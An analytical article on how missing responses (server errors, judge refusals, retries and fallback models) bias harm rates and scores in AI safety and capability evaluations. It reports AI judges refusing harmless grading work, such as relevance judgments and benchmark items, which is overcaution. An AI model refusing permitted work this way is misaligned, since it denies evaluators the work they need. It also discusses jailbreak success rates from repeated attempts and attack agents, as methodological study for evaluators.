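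Two other models are missing from the results. The provider rejected all 284 calls to Gemma 4 31B, so there was nothing to score. Qwen 3.8 27B returned 67 empty replies out of 284 (23.6%), and Epstein left it out because any score would rest on a biased subset of questions. Foster and colleagues kept a model with a higher failure rate and published its score both ways. Leaving a model out avoids a misleading score, but in a safety evaluation it would also leave buyers with no harm rate for a system they might be using. A harm rate with a wide margin of error would be more useful to them.

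### Server errors recorded as refusals

Server errors can make a model look safer than it is if the evaluator's software records them as refusals. For *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) ran 400 simulated attacks on a deliberately vulnerable test server, 100 with each of four models. An early draft reported that Claude Sonnet 4 had a refusal rate of 42%. Erdem later checked the full logs, found that all 91 events recorded as refusals were server-overload errors from Anthropic's API, and withdrew the figure.

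The software that ran the attacks caused the mistake by treating every unsuccessful API response from Anthropic as a refusal, except for rate-limit errors, which it retried. If a "refusal" occurred in the first two steps, the software sent the model another message stressing that the test was authorised; after that, it ended the run. A brief server problem could therefore end an otherwise normal test, and 39 of Claude's 100 runs ended early.

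Several pieces of evidence support the correction. All 91 entries contained the same overload message and no text from the model. The errors took about half a second, whereas real responses took 2.2 to 5.0 seconds, which suggests that the requests never reached the model. In one run, Claude carried out four steps before the fifth returned the error, although the standing instructions had not changed. Erdem searched Claude's logs for common refusal phrases and found none. Other developers reported the same error during the same hours.

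The errors made up only 8.0% of Claude's 1,135 calls, but an agent needs many successful calls in a row. If each call had an independent 8% chance of failing, about 74% of 16-call runs would include at least one error. Only 42% of the actual runs had an error, because the errors clustered. After one overload error, the next recorded step was another error 88% of the time.

Erdem reports that Claude completed the full attack in 61 of 100 runs and argues that the outage does not bias this estimate because it was unrelated to the model's behaviour. That would justify excluding the interrupted runs, but the 61% figure counts them as failures. All 58 runs without an overload error ended in a complete attack. Since every run used the same prompt and target, and the errors depended mainly on the time of day, those 58 runs are probably a much better guide to what Claude would have done without the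 outage. The published 61% considerably understates the model's ability to carry out the attack.

The outage also distorted comparisons between models. Erdem collected all of Claude's runs in one seven-hour window and the other models' runs at other times, so the overload affected only Claude. Alternating between models would have spread each model's runs across good and bad periods, making it easier to tell a server problem from a difference in safety.

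## What if the judge gives no verdict?

In the running example, 80 of the 1,000 outputs have no verdict. The log contains the full text of each one, but the judge declined to grade it or returned something the scoring software could not read. A user of the product would have received that text, harmful or not, so there are no grounds for counting these outputs as harmless, even when evaluating the deployed system. Another judge or a person can still grade them, which would be impossible if the model had never written an answer.

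### How missing verdicts lower the harm rate

Suppose a system produces 100 harmful outputs and 900 harmless ones, and the judge gives no verdict on 40% of the harmful outputs and 2% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outputs | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Unscored | 40 | 18 | 58 |
| Scored | 60 | 882 | 942 |

The judge scored 942 of 1,000 outputs and found 60 harmful, a rate of 6.4%. The true rate over all outputs is 10%. Despite 94.2% coverage, the scored rate is too low because 40 of the 58 unscored outputs were harmful. If the judge had left 5.8% of both harmful and harmless outputs unscored, the rate would still be 10%.

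Software that records unscored outputs as harmless does slightly worse, at 60/1,000, or 6%. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools for authorised attacks on computer systems, calls this the "unscoreable-collapse bias" and reports finding it in PyRIT, a tool for attacking AI systems automatically. Let *u*₁ be the chance that an attempt is unscorable if the attack really succeeded, and *u*₀ the chance if it failed. The likelihood ratio of a "success" verdict is how many times more often the scorer gives that verdict to real successes than to failures. Recording unscorable attempts as failures multiplies it by

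(1 − *u*₁)/(1 − *u*₀),

which is 0.60/0.98, or 0.61, in the example. The review expects *u*₁ to exceed *u*₀, because responses that trigger a provider's block, or that hedge while partly complying, are often the ones in which the attack was working. That is a plausible argument, but it needs measurements to support it.

### Which outputs judges decline to grade

*AfriGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark in ten African languages, comes close to providing them. Its researchers tried three commercial models as judges of other models' responses and counted the judgments that failed or were blocked. They retried each blocked judgment up to three times, so temporary connection errors are likely to account for few of these.

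| Judge | English: safe / unsafe prompts | African languages: safe / unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.4% / 62.9% | 10.8% / 70.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% / 5.2% | 0% / 36.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% / 0.1% | 0% / 0.1% |

Claude and Gemini gave no verdict on far more unsafe prompts than safe ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol gave a verdict on almost all prompts of both kinds. Whether an evaluation has this problem can therefore depend on the choice of judge. Claude rejected so many requests that the researchers stopped its run early to save money.

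How often Gemini failed to give a verdict also depended heavily on language. If it left harmful responses unscored at its rates for unsafe prompts and scored every harmless one, a system with a true harm rate of 10% in every language would appear to have a rate of 9.5% in English and 6.6% in the African languages. An evaluator could then conclude that the system was safer in the languages where the judge failed most often.

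That calculation needs an assumption because the "safe" and "unsafe" labels describe the prompt, not the response. A judge reads both, and it may decline to grade any response to a request for a phishing email, even if the tested model refused to write one. Many safety tests contain only unsafe prompts. For those tests, the evaluator needs to know whether the judge declines more often when the model complies than when it refuses, but the *AfriGuard* figures do not separate the two cases.

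Some judges return a verdict even on dangerous text. In *HandsOnAid* (2026), a test of a first-aid assistant, four judges from different companies were each called 664 times and returned a valid response every time. The researchers had mixed in 45 control answers, six of which contained a dangerous instruction added deliberately, and all four judges caught all six. First-aid questions are legitimate requests, so this was an easier test than jailbreak prompts would be. An evaluator could use the same method for jailbreaks by sending a candidate judge some outputs already known to be harmful and counting how many it declines to grade.

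### When the prompt alone stops the judge

A judge may refuse to give a score because of the prompt, whatever the response says. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, compared their small Brazilian Portuguese model with other models on a general benchmark, in which Claude graded each answer from 1 to 10. Claude refused to score two of the six items in the safety category, whichever of the six models had written the answer. The prompts almost certainly triggered these refusals, because some of the models refuse nearly all harmful requests and others comply with most of them.

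The software therefore averaged four items for the category instead of six. It calculated the average correctly from the scores it had but did not report how many there were. Menezes and colleagues searched their project's earlier reports and found the same gap in all eight that used this benchmark. The error logs did not show the problem because the API reports such refusals as successful responses.

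Their model averaged 9.00 on the four scored items. Depending on the two missing scores, its average over all six could be from 6.3 to 9.3. The missing scores did not affect the main safety result, because it came from a separate set of 218 prompts and a refusal detector that did not depend on this judge.

If only the prompt determines whether a judge gives a verdict, missing verdicts do less damage to comparisons, since every system loses the same items. They can still make the overall harm rate too high or too low. A well-defended system may produce the least harm on the most alarming prompts, so losing those verdicts raises its measured rate. Suppose a judge will not grade responses to the 200 most extreme prompts in a set of 1,000. The system recognises most of those prompts and gives harmful output on only 1% of them, compared with 6% of the other 800. Its true harm rate is 5%, but the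 evaluator reports 6%.

### Refusals that depend on the judge's instructions

Judges also decline harmless work. *JudgeSense* tested how often rewording an instruction changes a judge's verdict. It gave 25 judges 880 items from existing benchmarks, each with two wordings of the same instruction. In one of its four tasks, the judge chooses which of two passages is more relevant to a query about Covid-19. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 24.7% of these calls and Claude Opus 4.7 declined 5.1%. The other 23 judges had no recorded refusals on any task.

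Those zeros cover only refusals that the provider flags. If a judge wrote "I can't help with that" in ordinary text, the reply would be counted as malformed output, so the other judges may have declined a few items too. The roster includes no OpenAI models.

Of 1,000 calls to Sonnet on this task, 583 returned verdicts, 249 were refused and 168 returned malformed replies. An evaluator who counted every non-verdict as a format failure would report a format failure rate of 41.7%. Among the 751 calls Sonnet did not refuse, the rate was 22.4%.

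A new wording can also change whether the judge answers, so *JudgeSense* calls analysing only the answered items "selection on a post-treatment variable", meaning a variable that the experiment itself can change. If a judge declines all the borderline items on which its verdict would have changed, the remaining items will show perfect agreement, and the wording will appear to make no difference.

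The researchers first checked whether Sonnet looked different because it had answered a different set of items. The estimates barely changed when they used only the 187 of 250 items that Sonnet, Opus and Haiku all answered under both wordings. This restriction makes the comparison between judges fairer but provides no information about the items Sonnet declined. The researchers therefore calculated worst-case bounds, which allow for every possible outcome of the missing comparisons. Sonnet's verdicts agreed across the two wordings in 58.4% of the pairs used for the main estimate. With 130 pairs unresolved, the true figure could be anywhere between 48.6% and 74.6%.

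Revising a grading rubric can cause the same problem. If the new rubric describes the harm more graphically and the judge refuses to score outputs more often as a result, the harm rate among scored outputs can fall even though the tested system has not changed. Evaluators can detect this by comparing the number of unscored outputs under the old and new rubrics.

### Complete blocks and clustered gaps

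A judge that never answers is easier to deal with than one that answers most of the time, because nobody can overlook the failure. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted part of the user's last message in medical conversations and tested whether four models noticed that they lacked the information to answer safely. GPT-5.5 graded those responses without trouble. But when Afrasyab tried to use it to score the models on the original, complete conversations, OpenAI's input moderation rejected every call. These prompts were longer because each combined a grading rubric with a full conversation.

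Afrasyab used GPT-4.1-mini to judge the original conversations instead. This provided the missing scores, but a difference in scores between the original and shortened conversations could now come from the change of judge. Afrasyab reports the two sets of scores side by side, warns that they are not a matched pair and treats the baseline as supporting evidence.

Four judges rated the same blinded sample of 50 responses to the shortened conversations. The share they rated as appropriately cautious ranged from 66% to 84%, so changing the judge could shift the result by up to 18 percentage points.

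Partial gaps are more common and harder to notice. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had five judges use seven metrics to score 1,200 responses from an AI coach for dental hygiene students, so each judge should have produced 8,400 scores.

| Judge | Missing scores | Responses missing at least one score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 137 (1.6%) | 125 (10.4%) |
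| Qwen3.8 27B | 54 (0.6%) | 53 (4.4%) |
| Granite 4.2 30B | 7 (0.1%) | 7 (0.6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Gemma's missing scores were concentrated in longer prompts. Of the 137, 107 were for correctness and completeness, the two metrics for which the judge also had to read a reference answer. Qwen missed the most scores on instruction following, and 19 of those 25 were for responses by a coach built on another Qwen model. When DeShong and colleagues reran the missing items at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness, the same scores were missing again.

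Gemma also failed more often on truncated responses, giving no completeness score to 5 of 35 (14%), compared with 50 of all 1,200 responses (4%). The numbers are small, but they suggest that the same prompts can lead to failures at different stages. An evaluator who dropped both kinds of failure could not assume they were independent.

DeShong and colleagues kept only the responses that all five judges had scored on a given metric, so when one judge failed, the other four judges' valid scores were dropped too. They acknowledge that the gaps are not random and that the results describe only the responses every judge could score. Few responses were lost in the main comparison, where each metric kept between 378 and 400 of the 400 responses, and safety kept 398. The loss would be much larger if a study required complete scores on every metric at once, because the 1.6% of scores missing from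 Gemma affect 10.4% of the responses.

### Using a second judge

The easiest remedy is to send the unscored outputs to another model. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) studied models that researchers had rewarded for misbehaving, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the main harm judge. The judge's provider blocked some prompt-response pairs, so the researchers scored those with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash instead. Adding these scores barely changed the harm rates and did not alter any comparison between models.

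They also had both judges grade a random sample of 300 requests and found close agreement (κ = 0.88, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). This is good evidence that DeepSeek's verdicts are generally comparable with Claude's. It is weaker evidence for the blocked pairs, because Claude gave no verdicts on them to compare with DeepSeek's.

Even a mediocre second judge helps. If the second judge in the worked example recognises 90% of the 40 unscored harmful outputs and wrongly flags 5% of the 18 unscored harmless ones, the measured harm rate over all 1,000 outputs rises from 6% to about 9.7%, close to the true 10%. If a lenient judge recognises only 60% of the harmful ones, the measured rate still rises to about 8.5%.

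*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) shows that two systems with the same true rate of successful attacks can have expected measured rates of 46% and 60% if the judge's error rates differ between systems. Using a second judge only where the first gives no verdict can create such a difference. If the first judge declines to grade 20% of one system's outputs and 2% of another's, the second judge's leniency mainly affects the first system's measured rate. Having the second judge grade every output avoids this, and reporting both sets of results would show whether the ranking depends on the judge.

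An unreadable verdict may be recoverable without asking the judge again. *Context Over Content* (2026), which tests whether judges become more lenient when told the consequences of their verdicts, extracted a label in up to four steps. The software looked for "unsafe" before "safe", because "unsafe" contains "safe", then tried other patterns and numerical scores. If those failed, a small model interpreted the reply. This produced a label for all 18,240 judgments.

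A full set of scores is reassuring only if the last attempt to get a score can still fail. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) asks a judge up to three times for a score from 0 to 1. The final attempt accepts "low", "medium" or "high", and the software converts any answer it does not recognise to 0.1, the same score as "low". Every call produced a score within three attempts, but partly because this rule counts an unreadable answer as little harm. Replies to the final prompt supplied 1,751 of 99,715 scores (1.8%), so the effect on the averages is probably slight. The framework flags each score obtained on a retry, so readers can recalculate the results without those scores.

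Another option is a classifier, a model that is trained only to assign labels and cannot decline. *AfriGuard* trained one to recognise refusals in African languages, partly because commercial judges had blocked so much of its material. The new classifier found more refusals than an existing one had. *AfriGuard* suggests this is partly because the older one could read only 512 tokens and may have cut off longer inputs. A classifier therefore eliminates missing verdicts but can replace them with wrong ones, which are harder to detect.

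### Human grading and separate codes

People can grade a random sample of the outputs that a judge model leaves unscored. Suppose the worked example's pattern holds in a run of 100,000 outputs, leaving 5,800 unscored. If a person grades a random 200 of those and finds 69% harmful, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. Since unscored outputs are only 5.8% of the total, this adds about 0.4 points of uncertainty to the overall harm rate, far less than the 4-point error from recording them all as harmless.

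The sample for human review has to come from the outputs the judge did not score. Human checks of a judge usually use scored outputs, as in *AfriGuard*, where reviewers agreed with at least 87% of the judge's labels. Such a check measures the judge's accuracy on those outputs but cannot detect bias caused by leaving out the unscored ones.

Human grading also has drawbacks. The *AfriGuard* team used language models to write its unsafe prompts partly to spare people from exposure to them, and having people grade the outputs that a judge refused as too dangerous would concentrate that exposure. Human graders also disagree with each other. In Afrasyab's sample, one independent clinician credited the models with appropriate caution on 52% of the 50 responses and the other on 70%. Having two people grade the same subset would at least show how much they disagree.

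These remedies work well only if the log records why each verdict is missing. Separate codes for refusals and malformed replies, like those in *JudgeSense*, help the evaluator choose a remedy. A clearer instruction, a longer token limit or a better parser may recover a malformed verdict, while a refusal usually needs another judge or a person. Frequent refusals also suggest that the unscored outputs concern sensitive material, whereas frequent malformed replies may simply mean that the prompts are long.

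Counts of missing verdicts by system and by category matter more than a single total, because a judge that fails on 2% of outputs overall may fail on a third of those about weapons. Menezes and colleagues corrected their reports without collecting new data, by printing the number of scored items beside every average and adding a count of the judge's refusals for each model.

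## Do retries or substitute models solve the problem?

Retrying works when a request failed for a reason unrelated to its content, such as an overloaded server. A refusal is already an outcome, so replacing it with a later answer changes what the evaluation estimates. Some providers also offer to have another model answer requests that their filter declines. This fills the gap in the data, but the answer comes from a different system.

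### How retries change the harm rate

Suppose that each time a system receives a certain harmful prompt, it refuses with probability 0.90, gives a harmful answer with probability 0.02 and gives a harmless answer with probability 0.08. Attempts are independent, and the evaluator stops at the first answer. With one attempt, the harm rate is 2%. With up to three, the second attempt happens only if the system refused the first, and the third only if it refused both, so the harm rate is

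0.02 + 0.90 × 0.02 + 0.90² × 0.02 = 5.4%.

If *r* is the probability of refusal, *h* the probability of a harmful answer and *K* the maximum number of attempts, the rate is

*h*(1 − *r*ᴷ)/(1 − *r*).

As *K* grows, this approaches *h*/(1 − *r*) = 0.02/0.10 = 20%. That is also the harm rate among answered attempts, because retrying until the system answers removes every refusal from the results.

Retrying after a server failure does not change the harm rate. If the server fails on 20% of calls regardless of the prompt, the evaluator can recover the lost data by resending each failed call until a response arrives. That response is still a refusal 90% of the time and harmful 2% of the time.

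| Retry rule | Share of prompts with a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 2% |
| Up to three attempts, stopping at the first answer | 5.4% |
| Retry until the system answers | 20% |
| 100 attempts, counting any harmful answer | 87% |

The 20% figure is right for a user who resends the same request until the system answers and then stops. This takes ten attempts on average, which a script can easily do. For someone who asks once, the figure is 2%. An attacker who discards harmless answers and keeps asking has a 1 − 0.98ᴷ chance of success after *K* attempts, or about 87% after 100. A provider that suspends accounts after repeated refusals would lower these figures by limiting *K*.

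The number of attempts can also change which system looks safer. Suppose a second system refuses 50% of the time and gives a harmful answer 5% of the time. Its harmful-answer rate is higher than the first system's on a single attempt (5% against 2%) but lower if users retry until they get an answer (10% against 20%).

Evaluators can't calculate the effect of retries from overall totals if prompts differ in how often they draw refusals and harmful answers. Suppose half the prompts draw a refusal 99% of the time and a harmful answer 0.5% of the time, while for the other half the figures are 81% and 3.5%. The averages are 90% and 2%, from which an evaluator would expect 20% of answers to be harmful after retrying every prompt until the system answers. The actual rate would be 34%, because half the answers to the heavily refused prompts are harmful. Some prompts may never get an answer however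 often they are retried, for example if a filter always blocks the same text.

### Errors that depend on the output

Some technical failures are not random. Suppose the system in the first example refuses within seconds, but half of its answers, harmful or not, exceed a time limit. If the evaluator resends each timed-out request until something arrives, many of the lost answers will be replaced by refusals. Whether the evaluator resends the timed-out requests this way or drops them, the measured harm rate is 0.01/0.95, or about 1.1%, instead of 2%.

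Retries can also make the success rate too high. The evaluation software Inspect has a `retry_on_error` setting that reruns a test item after an error, and UK AISI's *Handling Errors* warns that this risks "distribution shift". In its example, only certain kinds of input trigger a bug in an agent. Those inputs get "re-rolled" more often, so they may have a higher chance of success.

Retries raise the measured success rate most when errors tend to end runs that were going badly. Suppose an agent completes a harmful task in 30% of runs, and half of the other 70% crash before they would have failed. Retrying each crashed run once raises the measured success rate to 0.30 + 0.35 × 0.30, or 40.5%.

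UK AISI advises evaluators to check afterwards that the results of retried items do not differ significantly from the rest. Inspect makes this possible by recording the original errors in a field called `error_retries`. The check is worthwhile, but retried items may differ simply because harder inputs cause more errors, and with only a few retries, a real distortion could go unnoticed. Evaluators who run every input several times can learn more by comparing retried and uninterrupted runs of the same input.

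Retries can also hide harm that an agent did before a crash. Inspect scores only the final attempt, even when it is set to score items that ended in an error, so evaluators who are measuring harm should read the interrupted attempts too.

Inspect does not treat a refusal as an error by default, but two settings can make it retry refusals. `fail_on_refusal` turns refusals flagged by the provider into errors, which `retry_on_error` then reruns like any other. `retry_refusals` sets how many times an agent repeats a refused step. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, it defaults to three retries for Inspect's `deepagent` and none for its `react` agent. If a single step had the probabilities in the first example, switching from `react` to `deepagent` would raise the step's harm rate from 2% to 6.9% without any change to the model.

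### Rerunning a small number of refusals

In *PentestEval*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on the stages of a penetration test, an authorised attack on a computer system to find its weaknesses. They reran failed API calls with the same prompt and settings, but never to choose among several answers. They also reran refusals with the same input and excluded refusals from the scores.

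That rule makes sense for a test of skill, because a refusal reveals little about whether a model can write a working exploit. In a safety evaluation, the same rule would discard some of the behaviour being measured.

The rule had little effect on the overall results because refusals were rare. In 648 initial runs of the two stages that produce exploits, Yang and colleagues counted six refusals (0.93%), four when models wrote an exploit and two when they revised one. Even if all six reruns had succeeded, the combined success rate would have risen by less than one percentage point. In the running example, where the system refuses 560 of 1,000 prompts, the same rule could raise the harm rate by up to 56 percentage points.

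The rule may have mattered more for Claude 3.7, which accounted for three of the four refusals to write an exploit. Its success rate at this stage was only 11%, and if each model had an equal share of the runs, it refused 3 of 36, or 8.3%. Yang and colleagues infer from the low overall refusal rate that most failures were attempts that went wrong. This is probably true overall, but Claude's output limit of 1,024 tokens was the lowest in the test and may have cut off some of its attempts.

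### A hundred responses to the same request

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how often simply repeating a harmful request produces a harmful response. They sent each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, with the same wording, to Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. The model ran at the default randomness setting of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. A request counted as a success if at least one of its 100 responses was judged harmful.

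| How the researchers judged the responses | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|
| No phrase from a list of refusals | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Qwen3 model following a written rubric | 50% |
| Informal reading by one researcher | About 42% |

All three automated methods had found a harm rate of 0% with one response per request. The two sets of results are compatible. If each response to any request had a 0.7% chance of being harmful, one response to each of 50 requests would have about a 70% chance of showing no harm, but about half the requests would produce a harmful response within 100 attempts.

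A flawed judge could produce the same pattern, because repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 0.7% of harmless responses, it will report harm for about half of all requests after 100 attempts at each, even if every response was harmless. The 100% figure is certainly inflated, since some of the responses without a refusal phrase were incoherent text. The 50% figure is more credible because the researcher read the responses and largely agreed with the Qwen3 judge about which requests had succeeded. But the researcher used no set criteria, and nobody has independently checked the judge's accuracy in this experiment.

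The percentages may not carry over to current models, but evaluators of any model need to state how many attempts they allowed. Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting the success rate against the number of attempts, and giving the baseline, a plain request, as many attempts as the jailbreak it is compared with. Otherwise, a jailbreak that tries 25 variations may look effective only because it gets 25 chances.

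### When another model answers

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes server-side fallback, which lets developers have another Claude model answer a request within the same API call when one of Anthropic's safety classifiers declines it. Developers either accept the substitute that Anthropic recommends for that type of request or name up to three models to try in order. Only a classifier's decision triggers the switch, so server errors, rate limits and refusals that the model writes itself don't.

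Scoring the substitute's answer under the requested model's name is a form of imputation, filling in a missing outcome with an assumed or predicted value. Here the evaluator assumes the requested model would have behaved like the substitute. Suppose a filter blocks 200 of 1,000 harmful prompts sent to model A. Model A gives 16 harmful answers to the other 800, and model B, the substitute, gives 4 harmful answers to the 200. Without the filter, A would have given 30 harmful answers to those 200, so the evaluation records 20 harmful answers for A instead of 46.

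| System | Harmful answers to 1,000 prompts | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| A with its filter and no substitute | 16 | 1.6% |
| A with its filter and B as substitute | 20 | 2.0% |
| A without its filter | 46 | 4.6% |

Each of the three rates is correct for the system named beside it. If an evaluator uses the 2.0% as A's harm rate, the error is the share of prompts that B answered multiplied by B's harm rate minus A's on those prompts. Here that is 0.20 × (2% − 15%), or −2.6 percentage points.

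Using a substitute model's answers can greatly distort a score. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Fable has extra classifiers and can fall back to the older Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, Mythos without safeguards wrote a full working exploit for known Firefox flaws in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. If the classifiers sent all these tasks to Opus, the score reported for Fable would be about a tenth of what the underlying model can achieve. Estimating what an attacker could do after getting past the classifiers requires the Mythos figure.

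### What the log records

Inspect records which model produced each output, so evaluators can separate the substitute's answers afterwards. According to UK AISI, `ModelOutput.model` gives the model that answered, `ModelOutput.fallback` names both the requested model and the substitute, and `model_fallbacks` collects the switches for each test item. The last field also covers calls made during scoring, which is useful because a substitute can replace the judge model for some verdicts.

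UK AISI states that when a substitute model answers, the API does not report why the first model declined. But according to Anthropic's current documentation, the response includes a marker at the point of the switch that gives the policy category. Evaluators who want to know whether the switches were mostly about biology or cybersecurity should check the raw response.

After a substitute model takes over a conversation, Anthropic usually sends later turns straight to it for about an hour. In a long agent run, a single flagged step near the start could therefore mean that the substitute completes most of the task. When a classifier stops a streamed response partway, the substitute continues from the text already written, so the final answer may combine text from two models. If the substitute is overloaded, the user gets the original refusal instead, so the same prompt can count as a refusal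 or an answer depending on traffic.

### When the combined system is the right one to test

It is right to evaluate a model together with its substitute when users get the same combination. Anthropic's apps automatically switched flagged Fable 5 requests to Opus and told the user. The API blocked flagged requests unless the developer had set up a fallback. A harm rate for Fable with Opus as the substitute therefore applies to the apps, but not to products whose developers hadn't set up a fallback.

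This choice can matter a lot in capability tests. In *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the testing company Vals AI ran a later version of the model with two Opus models as substitutes. On the SRE Bench benchmark, 195 of the 262 tasks involved a substitute at some point. The combined system scored 22.90%, but only 10.69% if those 195 tasks counted as failures. These percentages correspond to 60 and 28 solved tasks, so Fable solved 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone, or 42%.

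The 22.90% score is right for a customer who uses the same substitute models, and 10.69% is roughly right for one who uses none. Neither score measures Fable's ability without its classifiers. The 42% doesn't either, because the tasks that triggered no classifier may have been easier or harder than the rest.

Evaluators can compare models using only the tasks that involved no switch to a substitute. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that *Agents' Last Exam*, a test of long computer tasks, did this for Fable 5. On those tasks, Fable passed 22.8%, close to GPT-5.5's 23.8% and well above Opus 4.8's 15.8%. On tasks that involved a switch to Opus, the pass rate was 17.6%. Artificial Analysis (2026) published only a combined score for Fable 5, but it named Opus 4.8 as the fallback in the label and reported that the switch occurred on about 8% of tasks, so readers at least knew which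 system the score described.

Anthropic published separate safety results for the model and the product. On harmful requests sent through the API in seven languages, 2.91% of responses from Mythos 5 without deployment safeguards facilitated the harm, compared with 3.06% for Fable 5 with its classifiers and model switching turned on. The difference is within the margin of error, as expected, because the test covers 16 policy areas and the new classifiers cover only a few topics. The test is therefore a weak measure of how well the classifiers work on those topics. Anthropic also updates its classifiers on a different schedule from its models and describes the Fable figures as a snapshot from early June 2026, so a buyer later in the year would need a new test of the combined system.

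## How do benchmarks and tools handle non-responses now?

Benchmarks and evaluation tools have no common rule for non-responses. Some count each one as a zero, some leave them out of the score, and a few report the score both ways. Many of these rules come from capability tests, such as exam questions and coding tasks. A rule that gives cautious scores in those tests can make a system look safer than it is in a safety test.

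### Inspect's three outcomes

In Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, a scorer is the code that turns an output into a score. It can return a verdict, which counts toward the average. Otherwise, it either raises an error, for example because the judge's API failed or the test item has no usable reference answer, or marks the output as unscored, usually because the judge replied but the software found no grade in the reply. Inspect leaves errors and unscored outputs out of the average.

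UK AISI gives an example with four test items.

| Item | Outcome | In the denominator? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct answer | Yes |
| 2 | Incorrect answer | Yes |
| 3 | Error during scoring | No |
| 4 | Unreadable grade from the judge | No |

The reported accuracy is 1/2. Suppose instead that item 3 had failed earlier, while the model was still working on it, and the evaluator had turned on `score_on_error`. Inspect would then score the model's partial work. If that work was incorrect, item 3 would enter the denominator and the accuracy would be 1/3, although the model still got one item right.

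By default, Inspect stops the whole run at the first error. Evaluators can instead set a tolerance, such as 10% of the items. Inspect then finishes the run with a warning and gives the failed items no score, so up to a tenth of the prompts can be missing from the final average.

By default, Inspect passes a filtered output to the scorer unchanged, and the scorer typically gives it zero, which UK AISI describes as "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". With `fail_on_refusal` on, Inspect treats these refusals as errors and excludes them from the average, provided the evaluator lets the run continue. Suppose a model solves 35 of 100 hacking tasks, fails 35 and has 30 blocked by a filter. Its score is 35% by default and 50% with `fail_on_refusal`. If the evaluator also turns on `score_on_error`, the score returns to 35%.

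Inspect keeps information that could separate these cases. It has one label for wrong answers (`INCORRECT`) and another for empty outputs and detected refusals (`NOANSWER`), along with reason codes for failures by the model, the judge or the scoring code. But Inspect's default averaging converts both labels to zero before it calculates the results. If an evaluator runs each prompt several times, averaging can also discard reason codes that differ between the repeats. The original codes then remain only in the scores of the individual repeats.

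The same averaging affects Inspect's coverage counts, `scored_samples` and `unscored_samples`. A prompt with one graded repeat and one unscored repeat counts as scored. Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 prompts five times each and the judge fails at random on 20% of the outputs. About 1,000 of the 5,000 grades are missing, but the chance that all five repeats of a prompt fail is 0.2⁵, or 0.03%, so Inspect would probably report 1,000 scored prompts and none unscored. Neither count includes errors. In the four-item example the counts are two scored and one unscored, and a reader has to check the third item's record to learn what happened to it.

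Inspect would produce yet another harm rate for the running example. It would drop the 80 outputs without a verdict but send the 120 truncated or empty outputs to the judge like any others. If the judge labelled all 120 harmless, the harm rate would be 40/920, or 4.3%.

### How the rules differ

Benchmarks that run on such tools add their own rules. Among tests of ability, *Benchy* (2026) proposes a common format for benchmarks, *JMed48k* (Xun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses Japanese healthcare licensing exams, and *CheckerBench* (2026) has agents write programs that find faults in code. *Async-RBench* (2026) tests agents on asynchronous tasks, and *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) tests how well models imitate people answering surveys.

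*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) measures how often jailbreaks produce harmful responses. *BioDisclose* (2026) tests whether models disclose dangerous biomedical information, and *MobileWorldSafety* (2026) tests whether agents follow malicious instructions planted in Android apps.

| Benchmark | Measures | Rule for non-responses |
|---|---|---|
| *Benchy* | Ability | Invalid outputs and failed calls count as zero |
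| Xun and colleagues | Ability | Every question stays in the denominator, so a refusal loses the mark |
| *CheckerBench* | Ability | Refusals count as failures; technical faults get up to two more attempts, then go into a separate coverage figure |
| *Async-RBench* | Ability | Technical faults lead to a rerun; a missing score never becomes a zero |
| *When Synthetic Users Fail* | Ability | Refusals and invalid outputs stay out of the main score; a second score counts them as wrong |
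| Maple and colleagues | Harm | Clear refusals count as harmless; no stated rule for blank, truncated or failed responses |
| *BioDisclose* | Harm | Blocks by the provider count as harmless; a second analysis leaves them out |
| *MobileWorldSafety* | Harm | Tasks in which the agent never reaches the planted instruction leave the denominator |

*CheckerBench* and *Async-RBench* have the most careful rules for technical faults. Both count the system's own failures against it and rerun attempts invalidated by infrastructure faults. They also prevent reruns from raising a score through selection: in *CheckerBench*, a successful repeat does not replace a failed attempt, and *Async-RBench* never picks the best of several valid attempts. If scores are still missing, *Async-RBench* reports how many tasks and runs each average includes.

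*Benchy* stores a failed call as "null" in the individual records, which distinguishes it from a wrong answer, but it counts the null as zero when it calculates the benchmark score. Readers can undo this if they have the records, but not from the final score alone.

A benchmark's rule for unreadable replies matters more if its scoring software rejects many replies. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell if a formal mathematical statement matches its intended meaning. In one of its formats, it accepts a reply only if the whole text is "aligned" or "misaligned", and it never repairs a malformed one. *WORTH Benchmark* (2026), which asks models to solve murder mysteries, is more lenient. Of its first 30 runs, 22 returned a reply in the requested format, seven surrounded it with other text, and one broke the format but listed its choices legibly. *WORTH Benchmark* scored all 30,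 whereas a strict parser would have rejected eight (27%). It excludes runs from the content score if their replies remain unusable.

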